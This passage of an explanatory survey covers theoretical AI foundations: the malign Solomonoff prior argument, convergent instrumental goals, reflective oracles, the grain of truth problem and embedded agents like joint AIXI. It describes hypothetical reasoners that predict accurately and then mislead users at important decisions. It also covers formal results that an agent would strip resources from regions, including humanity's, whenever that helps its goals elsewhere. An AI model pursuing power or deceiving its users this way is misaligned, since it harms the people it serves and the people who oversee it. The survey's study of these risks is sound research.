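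5. Their program has at least as much weight as the programs that fit the data in a more direct way, such as by simulating the person's own world.
6. When an important decision arrives, the reasoners change their output to predictions that serve their own goals.

These reasoners care about what happens in the other world for its own sake, but care about the prior only instrumentally. Slepnev's paperclip agent, by contrast, tries to raise a probability in the prior as an end in itself.

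Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, estimates that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading one cell, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. He estimates that it takes a megabyte or more to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. Any program that fits such a person's data would have to account for that information, so specifying an extra universe could add relatively little to the program's length.

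The fifth step depends on the difference in length. Suppose the direct program needs 500 bits for our physics and 100 bits to find a certain camera and read its data, for a total of 600. The reasoners' universe also takes 500 bits, a rule for reading their output takes 40, and they divide their effort equally among 2⁵⁰ sequences of data they want to influence. The division adds 50 bits, for a total of 590, so the reasoners have 1,024 times the weight of the direct program. If the reading rule takes 60 bits, the direct program has 1,024 times their weight. These lengths are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

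Christiano thinks the comparison favours the reasoners because of what he calls the anthropic update. A direct program has to pick out the camera from all the places in its universe, most of which nobody uses to make decisions. The reasoners consider only places where someone uses the prior for an important decision, and they can concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the reasoners' universe a short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these restrictions would save the reasoners about 30 to 40 bits. Because the reasoners look for users whose machine already suits them, nobody has to choose a harmful machine, as Leike and Hutter did for AIXI.

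### Whether the reasoners could do it

The reasoners can study their own physics but cannot see the rule that turns part of their universe into output. In the discussion below *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic considered a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write 0, write 1 or do nothing. This leaves 3⁸⁰ equally likely rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The critic argued that the reasoners would do no better than chance, however intelligent they were, because nothing they could observe would help them guess the rule.

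Christiano replied that the direct program faces the same difficulty, because very few output rules read off exactly what one camera records. If the physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be an intricate pattern of cells moving through the grid, which would take many extra instructions to read. A civilisation can choose something much easier to read, such as the highest-energy events in its universe. It can also prepare many such places at once and ignore the rules it can't influence. This answers the claim that the reasoners can't beat chance, but Christiano's conclusion that they beat the camera depends on his judgement of how many rules read each kind of place.

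Timing is also a problem. A short rule for the Game of Life might read a certain cell from step 0, long before any life exists, so the data would eliminate the program before the reasoners could act. Xu answers that a later starting time can have a short description, and that the direct program also has to start reading at the right moment. Some rules might read a cell too often for any physical device to control it, so the reasoners would use a slower one.

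The essay *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that no computable universe contains anyone who uses the exact prior. The reasoners live in a program, so they can only study people who use some computable approximation. A useful approximation would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is very slow. The reasoners could therefore influence the exact prior but might have little influence on the approximations people use.

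The essay adds that a simulation of someone who is running the reasoners' own program must contain another copy of that program. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, so by the time the simulation reaches the output that person reads, the reasoners may already have produced it.

One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert who advises a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter also defended reasoning about the ideal prior first and correcting for its differences from real methods later. The essay's author answered that small differences can change a result completely, and gave the example of airflow theories that ignore the thin layer of air next to a wing's surface and so get the forces on the whole wing wrong. The discussion didn't settle whether the exact prior and its approximations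 differ in a similar way.

### Whether it would be worth their while

Simulating other worlds takes computing power that the reasoners could use at home. Xu replies that they need to do most of this computation only once and can then influence many worlds. In Christiano's restatement, a civilisation could also try this with only a 1% probability, which lowers the weight of its output by only about 7 bits.

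Reasoners with different goals may not cancel each other out, because the prior favours short programs so strongly that a single simple universe may have most of the influence over a given decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with 1% probability, or they could trade and agree on a common output. This trade has the same structure as the one between the clip agent and the staple agent, so it requires the same kind of dependence between their choices. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, doubts that this would be easy, since computable universes may be unable to reason well about one another.

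Everyone might also notice the danger and refuse to base decisions on the prior, which would leave the reasoners with nothing to gain. Xu points out that this fails if the danger goes unnoticed in even some worlds. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a user could remove the incentive by refusing to do what such reasoners want. Another replied that the user can't tell which beliefs come from them. It would just seem to the user that most available actions lead to disaster.

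In Christiano's argument, a program that predicts correctly for a while and then misleads need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. An instruction to switch would add length, but the program doesn't need one because the reasoners decide when to switch, and their decision follows from the laws of their universe.

The reasoners lose weight once they have misled someone, because the next data contradict their program. Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, answers that they can stop the altered simulation and start another that matches everything the person has seen. Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of a world, each with about as much weight as the real one. Wyeth notes that a program of this kind must also specify when the reasoners intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and a user should eventually learn to expect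 no intervention, though this could take many years.

### What the argument says about priors

Wyeth had rejected the argument because he thought the prior handled evidence correctly. He reasoned that if we are probably in a simulation, we should believe that we are. He partly changed his mind because the prior does not include the assumption that a computer inside the world makes the predictions. Under the prior, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a robot's camera, so a direct program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision maker. People already know this about themselves, so the prior may give the simulation more weight than they should. Wyeth still guesses that the prior probably isn't harmful in practice.

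In a review of Xu's essay, Kosoy traces the problem to the same source and thinks it extends far beyond the Solomonoff prior, threatening any agent that prefers simple hypotheses, states them in terms of its own percepts and can reason well about which universes contain simulators. A hypothesis about simulators can shorten the rules that connect such an agent's theories with its percepts. She concludes that a reliable defence probably requires hypotheses that describe the world from the outside, as those in her physicalism do. One commenter was less worried, because people rarely let abstract arguments about simulations outweigh what is in front of them. Like Kosoy, Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument depends little on the Solomonoff prior.

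Other proposed defences have weaknesses. The speed prior gives less weight to programs that run for a long time, and *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that something like it might let a predictor model a person without also modelling aliens. But Evan Hubinger argued that the fastest way to find a good predictor may be a quick search that produces a slower program with goals of its own. Another defence is to choose the universal machine using precise historical data, so that the reasoners could hardly know which machine to target. Xu notes that this assumes that simulating precise history is hard in every universe, and that reasoners in different universes can't coordinate.

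### Why indifference does not protect a region

The clip agent has no concern for staples, but it may still fill its own program with them to obtain clips elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, study a similar effect within one universe. They divide the universe into regions and let an agent choose an action in each region at every step. Some actions require resources, and the agent can spend resources from one region in any other. Its utility is a sum over the final states of the regions:

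$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant. This means that it has no terminal concern for the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

- Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region without using up any resources or taking any that its best plan needs. Then at least one optimal plan extracts them.
- If those resources make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
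- An agent that does care about the region still extracts resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than the greatest difference that the region's state can make to its utility.

In their toy model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. In one example, region A holds 0000 and region H holds any four bits. The agent starts without energy, values each 1 in A at 1 and is indifferent to H. Using A alone, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip every bit in A for a utility of 4, so every optimal plan destroys H.

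Some concern for H is not enough to protect it, because the third result applies as long as the best and worst states of H differ by less than 2 in the agent's utility. An agent that values 1s in H more highly would turn nearly every bit there into a 1 or burn it, which also changes the region in ways that someone living there may not want.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect powerful AI systems to leave humanity alone because there is more energy in space. Nearby energy is still worth something to the agent when there is more elsewhere, so the agent leaves it only if taking it uses more resources than it yields. The agent would trade with a region's inhabitants only while trade yields more than taking their resources. These conclusions follow from strong assumptions, including that the agent knows all the consequences of its plans and always finds the best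 plan. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for prediction. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions the significance of a group of theorems in which he includes the work of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

### When no resources can pass

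The theorems do not apply directly to separate programs. In the model, one region affects another only through the agent's resources. If nothing the agent gains in program P₂ is usable in P₁, then no action in P₂ can improve the result in P₁, and the condition for the second and third theorems fails. An agent that is indifferent to P₂ then has no reason either to take anything from it or to leave it alone, because all its actions there have the same utility.

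An agent can influence another program without sending resources there if a choice in that program logically depends on its own. The clip agent would never ship anything to P₂, but it has reason to make staples in P₁ if the staple agent's choice depends on whether it does. Christiano's reasoners would similarly use parts of their own universe to influence a decision in another. If they succeeded, the people in that universe might use their resources to serve the reasoners' goals.

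The model also assumes that the agent can choose a separate action for each region. A UDT agent can't always do this, because every program that calls S on the same input gets the same output. Suppose programs P₁ and P₂ both call S on input X. If S returns "dig", the agent gains a clip in P₁ and a town floods in P₂. If the agent is indifferent to everything in P₂, it returns "dig" even though it takes nothing from the town.

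## Why a universal agent cannot model its equals, and how reflective oracles help

The clip agent can trade with the staple agent only if it can predict how the staple agent reasons. The staple agent may be just as powerful, and it has to predict the clip agent in turn. AIXI weighs every computable environment, but it can't model an equal in general because no program can run another AIXI. This limit follows from an argument about prediction that holds however much computing power the predictor has.

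### An environment that does the opposite

Let ρ be a predictor that reads a string x of bits and returns ρ(1 | x), its probability that the next bit is 1. The predictor covers a class of environments if its probabilities converge to the true ones in every environment in the class. Let D be the environment that computes ρ(1 | x) at each step, then outputs 1 if this probability is at most one half and 0 otherwise.

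1. At each step, D outputs a bit to which ρ gave a probability of at most 1/2.
2. D is deterministic, so the true probability of each bit it outputs is 1.
3. If ρ covered D, the probability that ρ gives to D's next bit would converge to 1.
4. By step 1, this probability never exceeds 1/2, so ρ does not cover D.

For example, suppose ρ estimates the chance of a 1 as (1s so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, so D outputs 1. It then rises to 2/3, so D outputs 0, which brings it back to 1/2, and D outputs 1 again. The sequence is 101010…, a simple pattern, yet ρ never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. A better predictor would learn this pattern, but it would have a different D.

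If a program computes ρ, another program can compute D by running the first and reversing its output. Therefore, no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* contrasts this with the fact that, for each computable sequence, some predictor learns it.

One technical gap remains, because a program can compute ρ(1 | x) only to finite accuracy and may never determine whether the exact value is one half. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) closes the gap by letting D use an estimate with an error of at most 1/8. The bit D outputs then has a probability of at most 5/8 under ρ, so ρ needs at least log₂(8/5), or about 0.68, bits to encode it at every step. Suppose the data come from a mixture of all computable sequences in which D's sequence has weight w. Over H steps, ρ then needs on average at least 0.68·w·H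 − 1 more bits than the mixture to encode the data. With w = 2⁻²⁰, this lower bound is about 5.5 bits after ten million steps, and it grows without limit.

Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which he took to be a search for a universal learning machine. Solomonoff's predictor seems to escape the argument because it converges on every computable sequence. It can do so only because it is uncomputable, so its own D is also uncomputable and lies outside the class it covers. A program can still approximate the predictor in the limit, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that if D has a halting oracle, the same proof shows that no predictor of this kind covers everything that programs can approximate in the limit. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*,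 concludes that moving to uncomputable predictors still fails to answer Putnam.

### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose two AIXIs play this game repeatedly. The second player is part of the first player's environment, so the true environment would have to be a program that computes what an AIXI would do, and no such program exists. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a program can't even approximate AIXI's choices in the limit, although it can do so for a version of AIXI that accepts a slightly suboptimal result.

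Giving AIXI a halting oracle would not let it model its equals. It could then weigh programs that lack the oracle, but an equal opponent would also have the oracle, and a halting oracle answers questions only about machines without one. The same problem recurs with each increase in the agent's power, because its equals gain the same power.

Some environments that contain another AIXI have a computable equivalent. If the second AIXI always gets more reward from pressing a red button, a program that always presses the button produces the same percepts, and the first AIXI can learn to predict it. Over a limited number of cycles, a table of the second AIXI's responses would also work, but it needs an entry for every possible history, so it is usually far too long to have much weight in the prior. AIXI can therefore predict an equal whose behaviour is simple, but it has no hypothesis that predicts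 an equal by reasoning as the equal does.

### What the argument leaves open for approximations

Any agent someone could build is computable, so AIXI's hypotheses include it. But two such agents may be unable to model each other. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine that knows its opponents' design can predict them perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

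Approximate prediction of equals could still be useful despite the diagonal argument. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* lists three possibilities that its version of the argument leaves open: predictors that change with the length of the task, guarantees for a limited number of steps, and predictors for a restricted class of environments. For instance, a predictor that may use a million steps of computation per bit could cover environments that use at most a thousand. The D built against this predictor has to reproduce the predictor's computation, so D falls outside that class. An agent also doesn't always have to simulate its opponent. The proof-based agents that give to each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma each prove a statement about the other's code instead of running it.

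The argument rules out a class of agents that is closed under simulation and reversal and in which every agent makes exact, deterministic predictions of all the others. A theory of agents that model their equals has to give up one of these features.

### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty when studying learning. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, starts with a prior over the others' strategies, and always does what is best according to its beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' behaviour comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning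 some positive probability on the strategies the others actually follow.

The condition is hard to meet because the others are also choosing the best response to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is therefore to find a large class of strategies with two properties:

- A prior over the class gives positive probability to whatever strategies from the class the other players follow.
- A player with such a prior has a best strategy that is itself in the class.

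The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a small example. In each round, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Strategy k cooperates until round k or until the other player defects, then defects forever. Suppose a player is sure that its opponent follows strategy 10. If it also starts to defect in round 10, it gets 2 in round 9 and 1 in round 10. If it starts in round 9, it gets 3 and then 1. Starting in round 8 is worse than starting in round 9, because it earns 3, 1 and 1 over rounds 8 to 10 instead of 2, 3 and 1. The best response is therefore strategy 9, or an earlier one if the player discounts the future heavily, and either way it belongs to the same class of strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that the best strategy stays in this class whatever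 prior the player has.

They also note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, destroys this property. Suppose both players have just defected, and one of them thinks the other is probably playing tit-for-tat. Cooperating once would lower its payoff by 1 in this round but restore cooperation, which would raise its payoff by 1 in every later round. No strategy in the class does this, because the original strategies continue to defect and tit-for-tat copies the opponent's defection.

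The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive probability to each member. The class of computable strategies is countable, but an agent with a universal prior over it is, like AIXI, not computable. Later work by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that certain desirable properties can't all hold at once. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, more than twenty years passed before anyone found a rich class that solves the problem.

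### An oracle that may answer at random

The solution gives up deterministic answers. A probabilistic oracle machine is a Turing machine that can toss coins and query an oracle O. A query (T, x, p) concerns such a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability above p. T may itself call O. The oracle is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

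$$P[T^O(x)=1]>p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ always answers }1$$

$$P[T^O(x)=0]>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;O\text{ always answers }0$$

Here T^O(x) is the output of T when it runs on x with O as its oracle. If T always outputs 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when the probability of a 1 is below p. When that probability equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any probabilities.

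A machine L can query O about itself with p = 1/2 and then output the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability r, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

| Value of r | Probability that L outputs 1 | What the conditions require | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | O always answers 0, so r = 0 | No |
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | O always answers 1, so r = 1 | No |
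| 1/2 | 1/2 | Nothing | Yes |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin, so L outputs 0 and 1 with equal probability. A different threshold makes the coin biased. For example, if L queries with p = 0.7 and reverses the answer, it must output 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.3.

Other queries have several consistent answers. For a machine that outputs whatever the oracle answers about it at p = 1/2, r can be 0, 1/2 or 1. So there are many reflective oracles, and the definition doesn't rank them.

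The conditions also leave the oracle some freedom when a machine may run forever. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, but the conditions don't fix its answers in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the oracle has a single cutoff q in this range and answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above it. The oracle then treats T as if it always stopped and output 1 with probability q. Partly because of this freedom, no machine can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem, as Leike and colleagues prove.

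### Existence and limit computability

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. Their proof takes an arbitrary assignment of probabilities to all oracle answers and machine outputs, then uses the rules of the machines and the two conditions to determine which new assignments are acceptable given that one. An assignment that is acceptable given itself is a reflective oracle, and a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The oracle must be able to answer randomly, because if it had to answer L's query with a definite 0 or 1, each answer would lead to the other and there would be no fixed point.

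This proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure that approaches one. At stage k, it considers only the first k queries in a fixed list, allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each machine for at most k steps. It can therefore check in finite time whether a set of answers meets the conditions, judging only by these short runs. If a set passes, the procedure refines it at stage k + 1. If no refinement passes, the procedure goes back and tries another set. Each set has only finitely many refinements, so the procedure can return to any stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

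The resulting oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the correct one. In general, nobody can tell from the series how close it is. For example, a program can run another program and report "doesn't stop", then change the report to "stops" if the other program stops. The final report is always right, but as long as it reads "doesn't stop", it may still change.

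### Prediction with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, replaced the programs in Solomonoff's prior with machines that call a reflective oracle. The predictor first needs a way to use a machine M that might never stop. It builds a machine N that always stops (apart from cases of probability zero) and gives each bit at least the probability that M gives it:

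1. Start with p = 1/2 and query the oracle about M at p.
2. Toss a fair coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer.
3. On tails, raise p if the answer was 1 and lower it if the answer was 0, halving the size of the change each time. Then query again.

If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle's first four answers are 1 at 0.5, 0 at 0.75, 1 at 0.625 and 1 at 0.6875. N outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. N therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7, which matches M without running it.

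To predict the bit after x, the reflective predictor draws a machine N from the prior. It accepts N with the probability that N would have produced x, and otherwise draws again. Once it accepts a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. This procedure is itself a machine that calls the oracle, so it belongs to the predictor's own hypothesis class.

This class now includes the environment that outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability. The diagonal argument no longer yields a contradiction. Its second step fails because the environment has to call the oracle, and the oracle's answers make the environment's output random. The predictor converges to the true probabilities in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute, and in this one the true probability of a 1 is one half. The predictor can't predict the next bit any better than before, but its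 probabilities are now correct.

### Choice with a reflective oracle

An agent can use the same oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. In *Reflective Oracles*, the agent has a program for what would happen after each action, and a utility function with values between 0 and 1 on the outcomes. Let E be a machine that tosses a biased coin and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

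where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions. This exceeds one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about E at p = 1/2 and takes the action that the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, either answer is allowed. Other agents in the world choose in the same way. Each makes a single query instead of simulating the others, so the regress never starts.

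In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and let s be the probability that the second player chooses it. For the first player, heads is worth s and tails is worth 1 − s, so its machine E outputs 1 with probability s. The first player therefore always chooses heads if s is above one half and tails if s is below. The second player responds in the opposite way to the first player's probability of heads. The only consistent solution is for both players to choose heads with probability one half, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

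Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the oracle is reflective on the relevant queries, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. The table gives three two-player cases.

| Game | Action 1 | Consistent probabilities of action 1 for the two players |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | Heads | 1/2 and 1/2 |
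| Meeting game, where both get 1 if they choose the same place and 0 otherwise | Go to the station | 0 and 0, 1/2 and 1/2, or 1 and 1 |
| One-round Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 0 and 0 |

Classical game theory starts from a list of players and assumes they can randomise. With reflective oracles, the other players are an ordinary part of the world program, and the oracle provides the randomness. The reflective version of AIXI extends this approach to long interactions. Its hypotheses include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in such an environment, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium.

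### Why Bayes-optimal agents need not converge

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these tools to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix a reflective oracle and take the class of all environments that machines with this oracle can compute, which includes every computable environment. They prove that an agent with a universal prior over this class has an optimal policy that a machine with the same oracle can also compute. So when all the other players in a computable game are agents of this kind, the game is an environment in the class, and each player's prior gives it positive probability.

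Under Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, the agents learn to play well against each other if they know the game. If they must also learn what game they are in, they may never learn to play well, even with a grain of truth, because they can have the kind of perverse prior that Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with repeated Matching Pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The first could win every round by always choosing heads, and the second could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each player's prior leads it to expect zero reward forever if it departs from its current policy, so even winning one round in three seems better. Both correctly learn what their current policies earn, but neither tries anything else, so neither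 discovers that this expectation is wrong, and their behaviour does not approach an equilibrium.

A grain of truth guarantees that an agent will predict well what follows from the actions it takes, but not what would follow from the actions it avoids.

### Convergence by Thompson sampling

An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for some time as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. It doesn't maximise its expected reward over all the environments it considers possible. In Matching Pennies, the agent will sometimes draw an environment without the threat and test another policy, and what it observes will be evidence against the environments with the threat.

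Leike and colleagues prove that if all agents in a computable multi-agent environment use Thompson sampling over the class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response converges to 1. The agents need not know the game, the number of other players or even that there are any. The proof assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and computable discounting with a finite total. Limit-computable policies with this property exist because one can choose a limit-computable oracle.

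The result has two weaknesses that are easy to miss. First, it compares an agent's policy with the best one available from the agent's present position. If an experiment leads to a trap where every action earns nothing, all policies are equally good from then on, so an agent can lose nearly everything while exploring and still count as optimal. Second, the equilibrium is weaker than the one that fully informed agents play, because the agents don't learn what would happen in histories they never reach.

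### Players who know the game

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem concerns players who know the game and do what is best according to their beliefs, without added exploration. Leike and colleagues wrote that their class immediately satisfied the theorem's conditions. In the 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, point out that it neither constructed the required class of strategies nor proved the claim.

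The class of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute includes a strategy ζ with a useful property. For each strategy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it. A player can therefore use ζ as its belief about an unknown opponent and learn to predict any member of the class. If all players do this in a computable repeated game, then with probability 1 their behaviour eventually stays close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium. The players need not know that the others are Bayesian, although the 2016 paper mistakenly included this condition.

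The earlier impossibility results don't apply to this class. Nachbar's result requires, roughly, that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the random strategy takes with at least a certain probability. Wyeth and colleagues use another diagonal argument to show that their class lacks this property. Their counterexample is a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th machine in a list and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each must disagree with the counterexample in some round.

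Foster and Young's result concerns games whose payoffs have small random real numbers added to them. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, which almost never happens with such payoffs. But almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so games with these payoffs fall outside the class. When the payoffs are computable, the oracle can make the two expected values exactly equal, because its treatment of machines that don't stop affects the players' beliefs.

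The 2025 paper tightens a condition on Thompson sampling. The usual simplicity weights sum to less than 1, and a program can approach them only from below. Leike and colleagues had called this unimportant. Wyeth and colleagues find that sampling with such weights may fail to return an environment, so their theorem requires weights that sum to 1 and that a machine with the oracle can compute to any desired accuracy. The standard Solomonoff prior doesn't qualify. Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to an agent that predicts its own future actions.

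### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the agents call the same oracle. Suppose two players in the meeting game use different reflective oracles. The first oracle selects the equilibrium in which both go to the station, and the second selects the one in which both go to the park. Each oracle is consistent about machines that call it, but the first player goes to the station, the second goes to the park, and neither gets anything.

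The assumption that agents share an oracle therefore accounts for much of their coordination. In games with several equilibria, the choice of oracle settles which one the agents play before the game begins, so the theory doesn't explain why they play that one. The choice also affects which environments an agent can model. Wyeth and colleagues show that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, but no single oracle makes all of them computable. They find a common oracle hard to justify for players in general, but speculate that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is natural for an agent that predicts only itself.

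Actual agents don't have reflective oracles, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stress. Limit computability brings the theory closer to practice only in principle. When the procedure of Leike and colleagues moves from 10 queries to 11, a single set of answers can have about 121 million refinements (up to three new values for each of the 10 old answers and 2,049 values for the new one). An agent could also never know that its approximate answers are good enough. If it stops at a fixed stage, it is an ordinary computable predictor, and an environment with somewhat more computing power can do the opposite of what it predicts. Without an oracle, an agent with limited time would need sensible probabilities for mathematical facts about other predictors, which an agent with an oracle doesn't need.

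### Still outside the environment

Reflective AIXI can have hypotheses about environments that contain its equals, but like the original AIXI, it treats its own computation as separate from the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the problems this separation causes for AIXI, using a variant that predicts its own actions together with its percepts.

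The agents in *Reflective Oracles* are less separate from their world, since the world program calls their code. Their utility functions take that program's outcome as input instead of a reward, so such an agent could value the result of another program that the world runs. But someone has to give each agent a second program that describes what would happen if it took each action. This second program replaces the agent's own output and leaves everything else unchanged, including the outputs of other agents with the same code. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent predicts the copy perfectly, but both defect because neither treats the other's choice as depending on its own.

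## Agents that treat themselves and others as parts of one universe

Reflective AIXI can predict agents as capable as itself, but each of its hypotheses still takes the agent's actions as input from outside. If a single program instead produces both the actions and the percepts, every hypothesis describes a universe that contains the agent. The agent then has to predict its own behaviour, and its actions become evidence about which universe it is in. This evidence can lead it to cooperate with a copy of itself, whereas the agents in *Reflective Oracles* defect.

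Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in this direction in 2012 with a model they called space-time embedded intelligence, which places the agent inside the universe's computation to various degrees. In the most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Wyeth and Hutter write that this seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Later proposals keep more of AIXI. The agent and its surroundings still take turns, and the percepts still contain rewards.

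### An agent that finds its own computer in the world

Christiano (2011), in *AIXI and Existential Despair*, describes what might go wrong if someone built an approximation of AIXI and kept the usual separation. The agent, A, runs on a computer in an indestructible box. One wire brings in its percepts and another carries its outputs to the rest of the world. The universe follows short laws that A can infer, and about 10,000 more bits specify what passes over the wires. Several models then fit everything A observes:

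| Model | What A's outputs do | Length compared with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They set the output wire, and physics governs everything else | About 10,000 bits longer |
| 2 | Nothing, because physics governs everything, including A's computer and the wire | The same |
| 3 | Nothing, except that one particular string of 19 bits earns a large reward | Perhaps 100 bits longer |

Models 1 and 2 predict the same percepts, because A's computer obeys physics and puts A's actual outputs on the wire. They differ only in what they predict would happen if A's output were different, and AIXI's choice depends on those predictions. Model 2 has nearly all the weight, but it adds the same amount to the score of every action, so models like Model 3 determine the choice. If Model 3 is 100 bits longer than Model 2 (an invented figure), it has 2^9,900 times the weight of Model 1. A outputs the string, gets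 no reward, and then tests another model like Model 3.

A commenter objected that for every model that rewards a string, an equally long one punishes it, so the two should cancel out. Christiano thinks this very unlikely, because with a factor of 2^9,900, the cancellation would have to be almost perfect before Model 1 mattered at all. Another commenter pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as input, so they don't need any bits to describe them. But Model 1 must still specify where in the physical world the actions enter, which makes it longer.

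An approximation might escape this because it can't simulate a world that contains itself. It can check only a few of the bits that Model 2 predicts for the output wire, while Model 1 takes those bits directly from A. If A treats each unchecked bit as a coin toss, Model 2 loses its advantage after 10,000 of them. Christiano doesn't trust this escape, because it relies on the agent failing to realise that physics produces its behaviour. People can't simulate themselves either, but they still believe this about their own behaviour, and an agent that could watch its own hardware would probably conclude the same.

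### Joint AIXI

The obvious repair is to stop treating actions as input. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior ξ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. To predict a percept, it conditions on the history h and the action it is considering:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t),\qquad w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

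Here νᵢ is a universe and wᵢ its prior weight. Joint AIXI plans ahead as AIXI does, but with these predictions. It differs from AIXI in the second equation, which gives a universe more weight when the agent considers an action that the universe made likely. Conditioning on one action at a time is called action-evidential decision theory. Under this rule, Christiano's Model 2 no longer adds the same amount to every score. If Model 2 is certain that A will output 0, its weight falls to zero when A considers outputting 1, and the remaining universes determine the value of that action.

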